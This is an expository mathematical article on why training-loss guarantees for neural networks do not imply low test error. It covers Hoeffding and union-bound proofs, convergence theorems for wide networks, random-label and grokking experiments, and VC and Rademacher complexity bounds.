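# Generalisation bounds for two-layer and deep neural networks, and why training-loss guarantees do not imply test performance

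## Training loss, test loss and what a bound promises

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs are close to the known answers on a set of examples. But people usually want the network to give good answers on examples outside that set. Statistical learning theory, a branch of mathematics that began in Russia in the 1960s, relates a network's performance on the training examples to its performance on new ones.

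Results about neural networks include two kinds of theorem that are easy to confuse. A *training-loss guarantee* is a theorem that a procedure makes the error on the training examples low. The procedure might be gradient descent, which repeatedly moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error, or pruning, which cuts a small subnetwork out of a large network. A *generalisation bound* is a theorem that limits how much worse the network can do on new examples than on the training examples. A training-loss guarantee does not imply a generalisation bound. The reason can be seen in the simplest generalisation bound, whose proof takes a few lines, and has little to do with neural networks in particular.

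### Networks, losses and the gap

Write the input as a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers, for instance the pixel values of an image. A *two-layer network* with $N$ neurons computes

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j\,\sigma(\langle w_j,x\rangle+b_j).$$

Neuron $j$ takes a weighted sum of the inputs with weights $w_j$, adds a constant $b_j$, and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$. The network's output is a weighted sum of the neurons' results. The usual $\sigma$ today is the ReLU, $\max\{t,0\}$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Some nonlinearity is essential because without it a stack of layers collapses into a single linear map plus a constant, as Zhao (2026) shows algebraically in *From Approximation to Emergence*.

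A *deep network* with $L$ layers repeats the operation, each layer taking the previous layer's outputs as its inputs:

$$f(x)=W_L\,\sigma\big(W_{L-1}\cdots\sigma(W_1x+b_1)\cdots+b_{L-1}\big)+b_L,$$

where each $W_\ell$ is a matrix of weights and each $b_\ell$ a vector of constants.

The data come from an unknown probability distribution over pairs $(x,y)$ of an input and its correct answer. The training set is $n$ such pairs, sampled independently. A loss function $\ell(f(x),y)$ scores each prediction, and the two quantities of interest are averages of it:

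$$\hat R(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i),\qquad R(f)=\mathbb E\,[\ell(f(x),y)].$$

The *training loss*, or empirical risk, $\hat R(f)$ is the average loss of $f$ on the $n$ training examples. The *test loss*, or population risk, $R(f)$ is the expected loss on a fresh example from the same distribution. We can't compute $R(f)$ because we don't know the distribution. The "test error" in a published results table is an estimate of $R(f)$ from a finite test set. The *generalisation gap* is $R(f)-\hat R(f)$.

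For classification, the natural choice is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. The 0–1 loss has no slope for gradient descent to follow, so training normally uses a smoother substitute such as the squared loss. With labels $\pm1$, a prediction with the wrong sign is at least 1 away from its label, so the training error rate is at most the average of $(y-f(x))^2$ over the training set.

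By definition, test loss equals training loss plus the generalisation gap. A training-loss guarantee controls the first term and a generalisation bound controls the second, so neither alone guarantees low test loss. A classifier that always answers "cat" will have nearly the same error rate on training images and new ones, so its gap is close to zero, but it is useless. von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) warn about this in their non-technical survey, *Statistical Learning Theory*. They say a classifier "generalises well" when its training error is a good estimate of its true error, however large both may be.

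### Three places where error comes from

Even the best possible predictor, $f^*$, usually has a test loss above zero. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the example of predicting a person's sex from their height. If 60% of people who are 1.70 metres tall are male, even the best rule is wrong for 40% of them. So it makes sense to explain how much a predictor's test loss exceeds that of $f^*$.

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split this excess into three parts. Let $H$ be the class of networks under consideration, say all two-layer networks with $N$ neurons. Let $f_H$ be the member of $H$ with the lowest test loss, $\hat f$ the member with the lowest training loss, and $\tilde f$ the network that the training algorithm actually returns. Then

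$$R(\tilde f)-R(f^*)=\underbrace{R(f_H)-R(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{R(\hat f)-R(f_H)}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{R(\tilde f)-R(\hat f)}_{\text{optimisation}}.$$

(Bottou and Bousquet average each term over the random draw of the training set, which changes nothing in the algebra.)

Approximation error is the error that comes from restricting the choice to functions in $H$, and approximation theorems bound it. The classical ones show that two-layer networks with enough neurons can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region as closely as one likes. For functions with a suitable Fourier structure, Barron's theorem adds that $N$ neurons can achieve a squared error of order $1/N$. These theorems prove that such networks exist, but not that any algorithm finds them.

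Estimation error is the extra test loss that comes from choosing a function by its training loss rather than its test loss. Generalisation bounds give upper limits on this error, which typically grows as the function class gets richer and shrinks as $n$ grows.

Optimisation error is the part of the error that arises because the algorithm stopped at a network $\tilde f$ other than the minimiser $\hat f$ of the training loss. It is the difference between the *test* losses of these two networks, whereas a theorem about gradient descent bounds the difference between their *training* losses, $\rho=\hat R(\tilde f)-\hat R(\hat f)$. Optimisation error can even be negative, since $\tilde f$ may do better on new data than $\hat f$. A training-loss guarantee on its own therefore does not control even this part of the error.

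In practice, too, better optimisation does not always lead to better test performance. Bottou and Bousquet compared four gradient methods on models linear in their parameters, with computing time as the limiting resource. The two stochastic methods, which use one random example per step, were the worst at minimising the training loss but gave the best test loss for the time spent.

### The simplest bound, with its proof

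Take one predictor $f$, fixed before anyone draws the data, and a loss between 0 and 1. Its losses on the training examples, $Z_i=\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$, are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. Each has mean $R(f)$, and their average is $\hat R(f)$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded independent variables, then gives

$$P\big(R(f)-\hat R(f)\ge\varepsilon\big)\le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

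Set the right-hand side equal to a small number $\delta$ and solve for $\varepsilon$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(f)\le\hat R(f)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Nothing about the inside of $f$ enters the formula. It could have two weights or two billion.

This does not apply to a trained network, because training uses the data to choose the predictor. The claim about the $Z_i$ fails because each loss $\ell(\hat f(x_i),y_i)$ now depends on the whole sample through $\hat f$. The losses are no longer independent, and their mean is no longer $R(\hat f)$. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, explains this by considering what happens when a training example is swapped with a new one. For a fixed predictor, the two are interchangeable, since either could have landed in the sample. When the predictor is selected using the sample, the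 swap may change which predictor is selected.

He illustrates this with a team that chooses an archer for a competition by letting each candidate shoot once. If enough poor archers try out, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck. Similarly, a predictor that guesses at random between two labels has a less than 0.1% chance of labelling ten out of ten examples correctly. Among 1,000 such predictors guessing independently, the chance that at least one gets all ten right is about 62%, and anyone selecting by training loss will then choose a predictor with a perfect score.

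The repair is to demand that the bound hold for every predictor that training could have picked. Suppose $H$ is finite, with $|H|$ members, all fixed in advance. For each $f$ in $H$, the bad event that $R(f)-\hat R(f)\ge\varepsilon$ has probability at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the *union bound*), so

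$$P\big(\text{some } f\in H \text{ has } R(f)-\hat R(f)\ge\varepsilon\big)\le |H|\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving again, with probability at least $1-\delta$ every $f$ in $H$ satisfies

$$R(f)-\hat R(f)\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

That completes the proof. Since the inequality holds for all members of $H$ at once, it holds for whichever one the training algorithm returns, however the algorithm chooses it. This is *uniform convergence* in its simplest form. The probability is over the draw of the training data, so the inequality fails for some member of $H$ in at most a fraction $\delta$ of draws. We can't tell from the training sample alone whether it is one of those draws.

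The bound accounts for selection through the term $\ln|H|$, which grows slowly with the number of candidates, so choosing among many can loosen the bound only slightly. The lecture chapter *Generalization* gives the example of randomly initialising 100 networks and, without training any of them, keeping the one that fits the data best. With $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the allowance for the gap is 1.9 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for a single fixed network. For a million candidates it is 2.9.

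Zhao also gives a sharper argument for the case where the chosen predictor makes no training errors. A predictor whose true error rate exceeds $\varepsilon$ makes no mistakes on $n$ independent examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n\le e^{-\varepsilon n}$. The union bound then limits the test error to $(\ln|H|+\ln(1/\delta))/n$, without the square root. Even with zero training error, which is about the best case for a training-loss guarantee, the conclusion about new data still depends on $\ln|H|$ being small compared with $n$.

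Uniform convergence also resolves the problem with the optimisation term. Suppose training and test loss differ by at most $\varepsilon$, in either direction, for every network in $H$. (The proof above gives this with $\ln(2/\delta)$ in place of $\ln(1/\delta)$.) Then $R(\tilde f) \le \hat R(\tilde f) + \varepsilon$, and the training-loss guarantee gives $\hat R(\tilde f) \le \hat R(\hat f) + \rho$. Since $\hat f$ minimises the training loss, $\hat R(\hat f) \le \hat R(f_H)$, which is at most $R(f_H) + \varepsilon$. Estimation and optimisation error together are therefore at most $2\varepsilon + \rho$, and the training-loss guarantee does not bound $\varepsilon$.

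### A lookup table with zero training loss

von Luxburg and Schölkopf construct a case where everything rests on $\varepsilon$. Inputs are numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the correct label is $-1$ below one half and $+1$ from one half upwards. The classifier is a lookup table: if the input is one of the training inputs, return its stored label, and otherwise return $+1$. Its training loss is zero. A new input almost surely differs from all the stored ones, so the table answers $+1$, which is wrong half the time. Its test error is 50%, the same as for random guessing, on a problem that a single threshold solves perfectly.

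To apply the three-part split, let $H$ be the class of all functions. It contains the perfect classifier, so approximation error is zero. The table attains the lowest possible training loss, so optimisation error is also zero. The entire 50% is therefore estimation error. The table satisfies the strongest possible training-loss guarantee for any data set of any size. Large networks can fit randomly assigned labels almost perfectly, so the example is less artificial than it looks.

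Seldin gives a finite version, to which the theorem does apply. A university has $2n$ students, and the task is to predict from a student's ID number whether their birthday falls on an even or an odd day. The class $H$ contains all $2^{2n}$ possible assignments, and the sample is $n$ students picked at random, possibly with repeats. A learner can always choose a member of $H$ that fits the sample perfectly, but the sample covers at most half the students and the learner can only guess the rest, so the expected test error is at least 25% (nearer 30% allowing for repeats). In the bound, $\ln|H|=2n\ln2$ grows in proportion to the sample size, so the allowance for the gap is at least $\sqrt{\ln 2}\approx0.83$ however large $n$ is.

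### The held-out test set as a yardstick

The bound for a single fixed predictor is commonly used to evaluate a trained network on held-out examples. These examples are used only after training, so the network is fixed independently of them and the bound needs no correction for selection. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, states that for $m$ test examples, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true error exceeds the observed error by at most $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2m)}$. For $m=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$ this is $\sqrt{2.996/20{,}000}\approx0.0122$, or about 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence. This bounds the true error only from above. A two-sided bound at the same confidence allows a difference of about 1.4 points in either direction.

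Even this is pessimistic for good classifiers. Langford prefers a version that directly uses the binomial distribution of the number of errors, and he calls it "essentially, perfectly tight". If a network makes no mistakes on 10,000 test examples, the upper bound on its true error rate is about 0.03%.

The test set must play no part in training or selecting the network. If someone evaluates 100 networks on it and keeps the best, the finite-class bound applies again, with its margin of 1.9 points.

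Many bounds computed from the training data compare badly with those 1.2 points. A bound is *vacuous* if it is no better than the largest possible loss, such as "error at most 250%". The finite-class theorem gives vacuous bounds even for small networks. A computer that stores each weight in 32 bits can represent at most $2^{32p}$ settings of $p$ weights, so the class is finite and $\ln|H|\approx22.2\,p$. For a network with 1,000 weights and 10,000 training examples, the allowance for the gap is 105 percentage points. At 32 bits per weight, the bound drops below 100% only when there are more than about eleven examples per weight. An *overparameterised* network has more parameters than training examples, so this bound is always vacuous for it. Even a bound worse than a coin toss can count as non-vacuous, as does the bound of about 83% in Seldin's birthday problem.

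Langford gives two reasons for wanting a bound from training data. The first is that test examples have to be withheld from training, and for some combinations of problem and algorithm, adding them to the training set would reduce the true error from 50% to zero. The second is that learning algorithms already choose by training performance, so a theorem about when that is safe can guide their design. Testing can certify one finished network, but it doesn't show why that network works or which others would. The better bounds for networks are meant to provide some of this information. They either replace $\ln|H|$ with a finer measure of the class, such as its Rademacher complexity (roughly, how well its members can match random signs), or penalise only the complexity of the particular network that training found.

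### New data from the same distribution

All of this assumes that training examples and new examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Langford calls independent sampling the only unverifiable assumption in his framework, and says that everything that follows is only as sound as that assumption.

If samples are dependent, their average may not approach the mean, however many there are. One of Seldin's exercises is to construct identically distributed variables with this property, and $n$ copies of a single coin toss are an example. Their mean is one half, but their average is always 0 or 1, whatever the value of $n$. A test set made up of near-duplicates has a milder form of the same problem. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf point to drug discovery, where chemists label only the few compounds they had reason to test, so the labelled compounds do not represent the rest.

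The data distribution can also change between training and use. Seldin's example is a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then applied to Twitter. Accuracy may fall dramatically even though both are in English. Hoeffding's inequality does not cover this case, because the average loss on newspaper text estimates only the expected loss on newspaper text. A network with an error rate of 5% on 10,000 untouched newspaper sentences could have any error rate on tweets. The norm, compression and PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks do not cover a shift in the data either, because they rely on the same sampling assumption.

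## Why zero training loss does not settle test error

A proof of zero training loss does not by itself guarantee low test error, even for gradient descent on a neural network, which looks like a more sensible learner than a lookup table. Since 2018 several groups have proved that gradient descent brings the training loss of a wide enough network to zero. But their theorems hold for almost any labels, including labels that have nothing to do with the inputs and so cannot be predicted from them.

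### Convergence theorems for wide networks

Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, prove such a result for two-layer ReLU networks. They divide the network's output by $\sqrt N$, set each output weight $a_j$ to $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and leave it there. The input weights $w_j$ start as independent Gaussian vectors and then follow gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The inputs must have length 1, no two may be parallel, and the labels must stay below some constant in size. If the width satisfies

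$$N\ge C\,\frac{n^6}{\lambda_0^4\,\delta^3}$$

for a suitable constant $C$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the random initial weights, the squared training loss at time $t$ obeys

$$\hat R(t)\le e^{-\lambda_0 t}\,\hat R(0).$$

Here $\lambda_0$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the $n\times n$ matrix $H^\infty$ with entries

$$H^\infty_{ij}=\langle x_i,x_j\rangle\;P\big(\langle w,x_i\rangle\ge0\text{ and }\langle w,x_j\rangle\ge0\big),$$

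where $w$ is a random Gaussian vector. Two inputs that point in similar directions switch on many of the same neurons and have a large entry. As long as no two inputs are parallel, $\lambda_0$ is positive. We can compute it without looking at a single label.

The proof tracks the network's predictions on the training inputs rather than its weights. Let $u(t)$ be the vector of the $n$ predictions and $y$ the vector of labels. Under gradient flow, $\dot u=H(t)(y-u)$, where $H(t)$ is the finite-width version of $H^\infty$ at the current weights. In a very wide network each weight vector barely moves, so $H(t)$ stays close to $H^\infty$ and its smallest eigenvalue stays above $\lambda_0/2$. Therefore

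$$\frac{d}{dt}\|y-u\|^2=-2\,(y-u)^\top H(t)\,(y-u)\le-\lambda_0\|y-u\|^2,$$

and the error decays exponentially. The labels enter only as a target, and any other bounded target would do as well. (Networks that stay this close to their initial weights are in the *neural tangent kernel regime*, where they behave like linear models in fixed features.)

The width condition requires networks far wider than those used in practice. For 50,000 training examples, $n^6$ is already about $10^{28}$. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019) greatly reduce the required width in *Towards moderate overparameterization*. They show that, for smooth activations and typical inputs, gradient descent fits any labels once $Nd$, the number of weights it trains, is of order $n^2$. With 50,000 inputs of 2,352 numbers each, that is about a million neurons, ignoring constants. Their condition for ReLU networks requires roughly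 500 million neurons. They also observe that real networks seem to need only a constant factor more parameters than examples.

In *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018) prove that gradient descent reaches zero training loss on deep networks when the width of every layer exceeds some large polynomial in $n$, $L$ and $1/s$, where $s$ is the smallest distance between two training inputs. Some separation is necessary because no function can fit two identical inputs with different labels. The labels need only be bounded. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song state that the paper "does not explicitly cover generalization to test data". In *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures Beyond the NTK*, Wang (2026) goes beyond the kernel regime and covers transformers, but the conclusion still concerns only the training loss.

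### Coin-flip labels

Suppose the inputs come uniformly from the unit sphere and each label is a fair coin flip, $+1$ or $-1$, independent of everything else. With probability one, no two inputs are parallel. The labels are also bounded, so the theorem of Du and colleagues applies, and a wide enough network reaches zero training loss.

Now draw a new example $(x,y)$. Its label is independent of $x$ and of the whole training set. Whatever function $\hat f$ has come out of training, pruning or any other procedure,

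$$P\big(\text{the sign of }\hat f(x)\text{ differs from }y\big)=\tfrac12 .$$

The squared loss fares no better. It equals $1+\mathbb E[\hat f(x)^2]$, so the network can at best match a predictor that always answers 0.

Every assumption of the theorem holds in this case, yet the test error is one half. The assumptions therefore cannot guarantee a test error below one half, and any proof of a better guarantee would need stronger assumptions. For the same reason, any bound on the gap between training and test error that follows from these assumptions alone must allow a gap of at least one half.

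More basically, the theorem's statement contains no data distribution. It takes the $n$ examples as given, and its $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure over the random initial weights, rather than over the draw of the data as in a generalisation bound.

No classifier can do well on coin-flip labels, but test error can also be near one half when the label is a fixed function of the input, so that a perfect classifier exists. Seldin's birthday problem is an example, and its test error approaches one half as the number of students grows. To meet the theorem's conditions as well, take $M$ distinct inputs, no two of them parallel, and fix each input's label by a single coin flip. Let $M$ be far larger than $n^2$, so that a sample of $n$ rarely contains a repeat. Averaged over all labellings, the expected test error is at least $\tfrac12(1-n/M)$, so it is at least this large for some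 particular labelling. On that labelling, the network fits its training data but does little better than guessing, even though a perfect rule exists.

This is a small instance of a no-free-lunch theorem. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) cites a version in which every learning algorithm has some data distribution on which it very probably returns a classifier with high error.

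### Ordinary networks on random labels

Nobody trains networks with $10^{28}$ neurons, so it is reasonable to ask whether these results apply to networks that people use. Before the theorems appeared, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) had answered this question with an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, which Du and colleagues present their theorem as explaining. Zhang's team trained standard image classifiers twice, once on the true labels and once after replacing every training label with a random one, with the same architecture, optimiser and optimiser settings.

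They used CIFAR10, which has 50,000 small training images in 10 classes, and ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes. They also switched the usual forms of *regularisation* on and off, which are additions to training meant to favour simpler networks. Weight decay pulls all weights towards zero, data augmentation adds altered copies of the images, such as random crops, and dropout sets the outputs of randomly chosen neurons to zero during training. The table gives some of their accuracies in per cent.

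| Data and network | Labels | Regularisation | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, Inception | true | random crops, weight decay | 100.0 | 89.05 |
| CIFAR10, Inception | true | none | 100.0 | 85.75 |
| CIFAR10, Inception | random | none | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| CIFAR10, two-layer, 512 neurons | true | weight decay | 99.80 | 50.39 |
| CIFAR10, two-layer, 512 neurons | true | none | 100.0 | 50.51 |
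| CIFAR10, two-layer, 512 neurons | random | none | 99.34 | 10.61 |
| ImageNet, Inception V3 | true | augmentation, dropout, weight decay | 92.18 | 77.84 |
| ImageNet, Inception V3 | true | none | 99.53 | 59.80 |
| ImageNet, Inception V3 | random | dropout, weight decay | 91.18 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet, Inception V3 | random | none | 95.20 | 0.11 |

Chance accuracy is 10% on CIFAR10 and 0.1% on ImageNet, so the networks trained on random labels perform as expected from the coin-flip calculation. In the two-layer rows, a network with only 512 neurons, far below the width in any of the theorems, fits over 99% of 50,000 random labels. Training on random labels took longer than on the true labels by only a small constant factor.

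Zhang and colleagues also kept the true labels but scrambled the images, either by shuffling the pixels of each image in its own random order or by replacing the images with Gaussian noise. The networks again reached zero training error. Pure noise contains no information about the labels, so test accuracy in that case can only be at chance. Training started making progress sooner on these scrambled images than on real images with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because noise images lie further apart than natural images of the same category. This agrees with the later theorem of Allen-Zhu and colleagues, in which the number of training steps grows as $1/s^2$ as the separation $s$ between inputs shrinks.

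Another series of experiments corrupted only a fraction of the CIFAR10 labels. Training error was zero at every level of corruption, while test error rose steadily to 90% as the corrupted fraction approached one. Zero training error is therefore compatible with any test error between the level reached with uncorrupted labels and 90%.

Regularisation does not explain the difference. The table shows that it helps on true labels, by about 3 points for Inception on CIFAR10 and by 18 on ImageNet, but networks without it still do far better than chance, and most networks with it still fit random labels. AlexNet, an older image classifier, was an exception because it failed to fit random labels with weight decay on. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the reason these networks are easy to optimise must be different from the reason they generalise.

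### True labels and a bad starting point

High test error is unavoidable when the labels are random. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, tested whether networks with zero training error on real, learnable labels all perform about equally well on test data. They changed only where training starts.

They made several copies of each training image, blanked out a random subset of pixels in each copy, and gave every copy a random label. They trained a network on these copies until it fitted the random labels perfectly. They then trained the network from those weights on the original images with the true labels, using plain stochastic gradient descent. For comparison, they trained the same architecture on the true labels from ordinary random weights.

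On CIFAR10, a ResNet18 (a standard deep image classifier) reached 100% training accuracy from both random weights and the bad start, but its test accuracy was 84.8% from random weights and 56.0% from the bad start. On CIFAR100, a version with 100 classes, the bad start lowered test accuracy by as much as 40 points. Each of these networks is a *global minimum* in the sense that it classifies the training set perfectly, so a theorem that guarantees a global minimum does not distinguish between them.

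The distance the weights moved suggests a reason. ResNet18's weights moved by about 0.95 of their final overall size when training started from random weights, but by only about 0.21 from the bad start. Liu and colleagues interpret this as gradient descent changing the bad network just enough to fit the new labels.

Regularisation had much more effect here than in the random-label tests. With data augmentation and weight decay together, the two starting points gave 94.7% and 94.2%. Momentum alone, which carries over part of each step into the next, gave 89.2% and 89.0%. Liu and colleagues argue from this that explicit regularisation matters more than people had thought. I don't think this really conflicts with the results of Zhang and colleagues, who always started from random weights. Plain gradient descent seems to do well from a good starting point, and regularisation can make up for a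 bad one.

Nobody would pretrain on nonsense in practice, and the experiment lies outside the convergence theorems because they assume random initial weights. It still shows that fitting real labels does not guarantee low test error.

### Grokking: the same run, before and after

Even a single training run from random weights can pass through both outcomes. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer with about 400,000 parameters to fill in the table of a mathematical operation. Their best-known example uses division modulo 97. They trained the network on a random half of the table's 9,312 entries, with each number represented by a symbol unrelated to the others.

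Training accuracy on half of the division table was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely rose until about 100,000 steps and approached 100% only near one million. This late improvement is called *grokking*. A network stopped at 10,000 steps would have fitted its training data but learned almost nothing about division.

Longer training does not always lead to generalisation. For $x^3+xy^2+y$ modulo 97, the network did not generalise within the allotted steps, even when trained on 95% of the table. The delay between fitting the training data and generalising was typical when the training set was barely large enough. With more data, the training and test curves stayed closer together.

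There is still no single accepted cause of grokking, the delay between fitting the training data and generalising. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) gave an early explanation in *Omnigrok*. Training loss is L-shaped when plotted against the overall size of the weights, while test loss is U-shaped. A network with large weights can therefore be on the flat part of the L, where it fits the training data, while its test loss is still high. Liu et al. used this explanation to induce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to remove it from arithmetic tasks. Other researchers attribute the delay to the network leaving the neural tangent kernel regime late, when it starts learning new features.

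In 2026 Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, gave what they describe as the first complete proof of grokking, and their model learns no features at all. It is linear regression on fixed features with weight decay, with more features than examples. The mechanism is visible in one line of algebra. The training data can only push the weight vector in directions spanned by the training examples' features. Let $v_t$ be the part of the weights perpendicular to all of those after $t$ steps. It has no effect on any training prediction, and only weight decay acts on it:

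$$v_{t+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)\,v_t,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ the strength of the weight decay. So the leftovers of the random initial weights go on spoiling predictions for new inputs for something like $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, long after the training loss is small. If $\eta\lambda=10^{-6}$, merely halving $v_t$ takes about 693,000 steps. Xu and colleagues prove that, for suitable data, one can make the delay as long as one likes by choosing a small enough $\lambda$.

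Weight decay can't fully explain grokking, because Power and colleagues used none in their division run. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analyse a model that groks without it. Each input has one "core" feature, equal to the correct label times a small number $\varepsilon$, and $d$ "nuisance" features of pure noise. The model quickly uses the noise to fit the training labels and learns the core feature much more slowly, on a time scale of order $1/\varepsilon$. If $\theta$ is the contribution of the core feature and $w$ is the vector of nuisance weights, test accuracy is $\Phi(\theta/\|w\|)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so accuracy is exactly 50% when $\theta=0$.

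The outcome then depends on whether there are more nuisance features than examples. When $d<n$, the noise cannot fit the labels exactly, so some squared loss remains even if training accuracy is perfect. This loss slowly increases $\theta$ unless strong weight decay holds it down. When $d>n$, the noise fits the labels exactly, so no loss remains to drive learning of the core feature, and test accuracy stays at 50% in the limit of a weak signal. The labels can be learned perfectly from one feature, but the model fails to learn them because its training loss reaches zero too soon.

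Gning and Dohmatob warn that different mechanisms can produce similar learning curves, and the evidence so far supports this. Predictions of when a real network will grok are still approximate. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) derives a boundary for grokking by comparing how fast networks memorise with how fast they generalise, but five observed cases fell on the wrong side of it.

### But ordinary training does generalise

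People routinely train networks to near-zero loss on natural data, and the networks work. Even with every regulariser off, Inception classified 85.75% of new CIFAR10 images correctly. This is compatible with the coin-flip argument, which concerns what follows from a theorem's assumptions, because those assumptions do not include that the data are natural images. A proof that a network will do well on natural images needs an assumption about what makes them special.

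*Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2019) bounds the test error of two-layer ReLU networks. With about $1/\varepsilon^2$ training examples and $1/\varepsilon$ steps of gradient descent, the network misclassifies at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new examples. The theorem additionally assumes that the features of the neural tangent kernel separate the two classes with a margin. Ji and Telgarsky point out that this margin can be used to distinguish true labels from random ones. If random labels kept a fixed margin as the training set grew, the theorem would imply that the network could predict coin flips. Theorems on benign overfitting, where a network fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts well, also assume that the labels contain some signal.

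An assumption about the algorithm alone can guarantee a small gap between training and test error, but not low test error, because the coin-flip calculation holds for every algorithm. If training always returns a network from a small, fixed class, the finite-class bound from the previous section applies whatever the labels are. Training error on coin-flip labels must then be near one half, so no guarantee of zero training loss can hold for all labels. Sterkenburg and colleagues use this reasoning to interpret the experiment of Zhang and colleagues. If the networks that training can reach formed a simple class, training error on random labels would have been high, and it was not.

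A popular response is that gradient descent prefers simple functions among those that fit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this explains good test performance only if simple functions tend to be right about the data in question, and that proponents often assume this without argument. The assumption fails when $M$ inputs are labelled by coin flips, because a preference for simple functions, however strong, then does not improve test error on average.

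When gradient descent can fit any labels, a useful bound on the gap between training and test error must contain some quantity that changes when the labels are scrambled. A theorem can assume a favourable value for this quantity, as Ji and Telgarsky do with the margin, or we can measure it in the trained network and put the measured value into the bound. The size of the weights is a natural candidate, since a network may need larger weights to fit random labels than to fit real ones.

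## Bounds for two-layer networks from the size of the weights

To account for selection, the finite-class bound counts the networks in the class, but for an overparameterised network this count is far too large. The classical refinement counts labellings instead, and that count is also far too large. Bounds based on the size of the weights can do better, because a network can have many neurons without having large weights.

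### Counting labellings: the VC dimension

There are infinitely many two-layer networks with $N$ neurons and real-valued weights, but they can label $n$ given inputs as positive or negative in at most $2^n$ ways. The *VC dimension* of a class, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size $V$ of the largest set of inputs that members of the class can label in all $2^V$ ways. Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3 because they can label the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but cannot label any four points in all sixteen.

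A class of VC dimension $V$ can label $n>V$ inputs in at most $(en/V)^V$ ways, which is far fewer than $2^n$ when $n$ is much larger than $V$. With some extra work, we can replace $|H|$ with this count and get a bound on the gap of order $\sqrt{V/n}$, ignoring logarithms.

For ReLU networks, $V$ is at least roughly as large as the number of weights. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (Lei and Xie, 2026) gives the resulting allowance for two layers as $\sqrt{dN/n}$, up to constants and logarithms. The paper's largest network has $N = 2^{18}$ neurons and $d = 1{,}024$ inputs, and is trained on $n = 13{,}007$ examples, so $\sqrt{dN/n}$ is about 144 and the bound is vacuous.

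A ReLU network with $n$ neurons can give any labels to any $n$ distinct inputs. Choose a direction in which the inputs have different projections $z_1<\dots<z_n$, and let neuron $j$ switch on between $z_{j-1}$ and $z_j$. Neuron $j$ is then zero on all earlier inputs and positive on input $j$, so we can choose the output weights one at a time to get each label right. A class of networks with $2n$ neurons therefore has VC dimension at least $2n$. Its $2n$ freely labelled inputs can correspond to the students in Seldin's birthday problem, where the expected test error is at least 25% despite zero training error. Even a better proof therefore cannot give a useful bound for such networks unless it uses more information than the class they belong to.

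Bartlett (1998) showed in *The Sample Complexity of Pattern Classification with Neural Networks* that the size of the weights can provide this information. He considered two-layer networks of sigmoid neurons, whose outputs level off for large inputs, and assumed that the magnitudes of the weights entering each neuron sum to at most $A$. Then, for any number of neurons, the test error is at most an error estimate from the training data plus a term of order $A^3\sqrt{(\ln d)/n}$, up to logarithmic factors.

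### Matching random signs

Later proofs of this kind mostly use Rademacher complexity, which makes the argument much shorter. The *Rademacher complexity* of a class $F$ on the training inputs is

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}(F)=\frac1n\,\mathbb E_s\,\sup_{f\in F}\,\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i f(x_i),$$

where the $s_i$ are independent fair coin flips, $+1$ or $-1$. For each set of flips we find the function in $F$ whose outputs agree with them best, and then we average over the flips. A single fixed function has complexity 0, because its agreements and disagreements cancel on average. If the functions in $F$ have outputs between $-1$ and $1$ and can reproduce every pattern of signs on the inputs, the complexity is 1. This is close to what Zhang and colleagues measured when they trained networks on random labels.

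Let $\ell\circ F$ be the class of functions $(x,y)\mapsto\ell(f(x),y)$ for $f$ in $F$, with losses between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ in $F$ satisfies

$$R(f)\le\hat R(f)+2\,\hat{\mathfrak R}(\ell\circ F)+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The random signs come from comparing the training set with a second, imaginary sample of the same size. Swapping an example with its counterpart in the second sample does not change the probabilities, but it flips the sign of the difference between their losses. The largest difference between the two samples' average losses therefore behaves like a supremum of sums with random signs.

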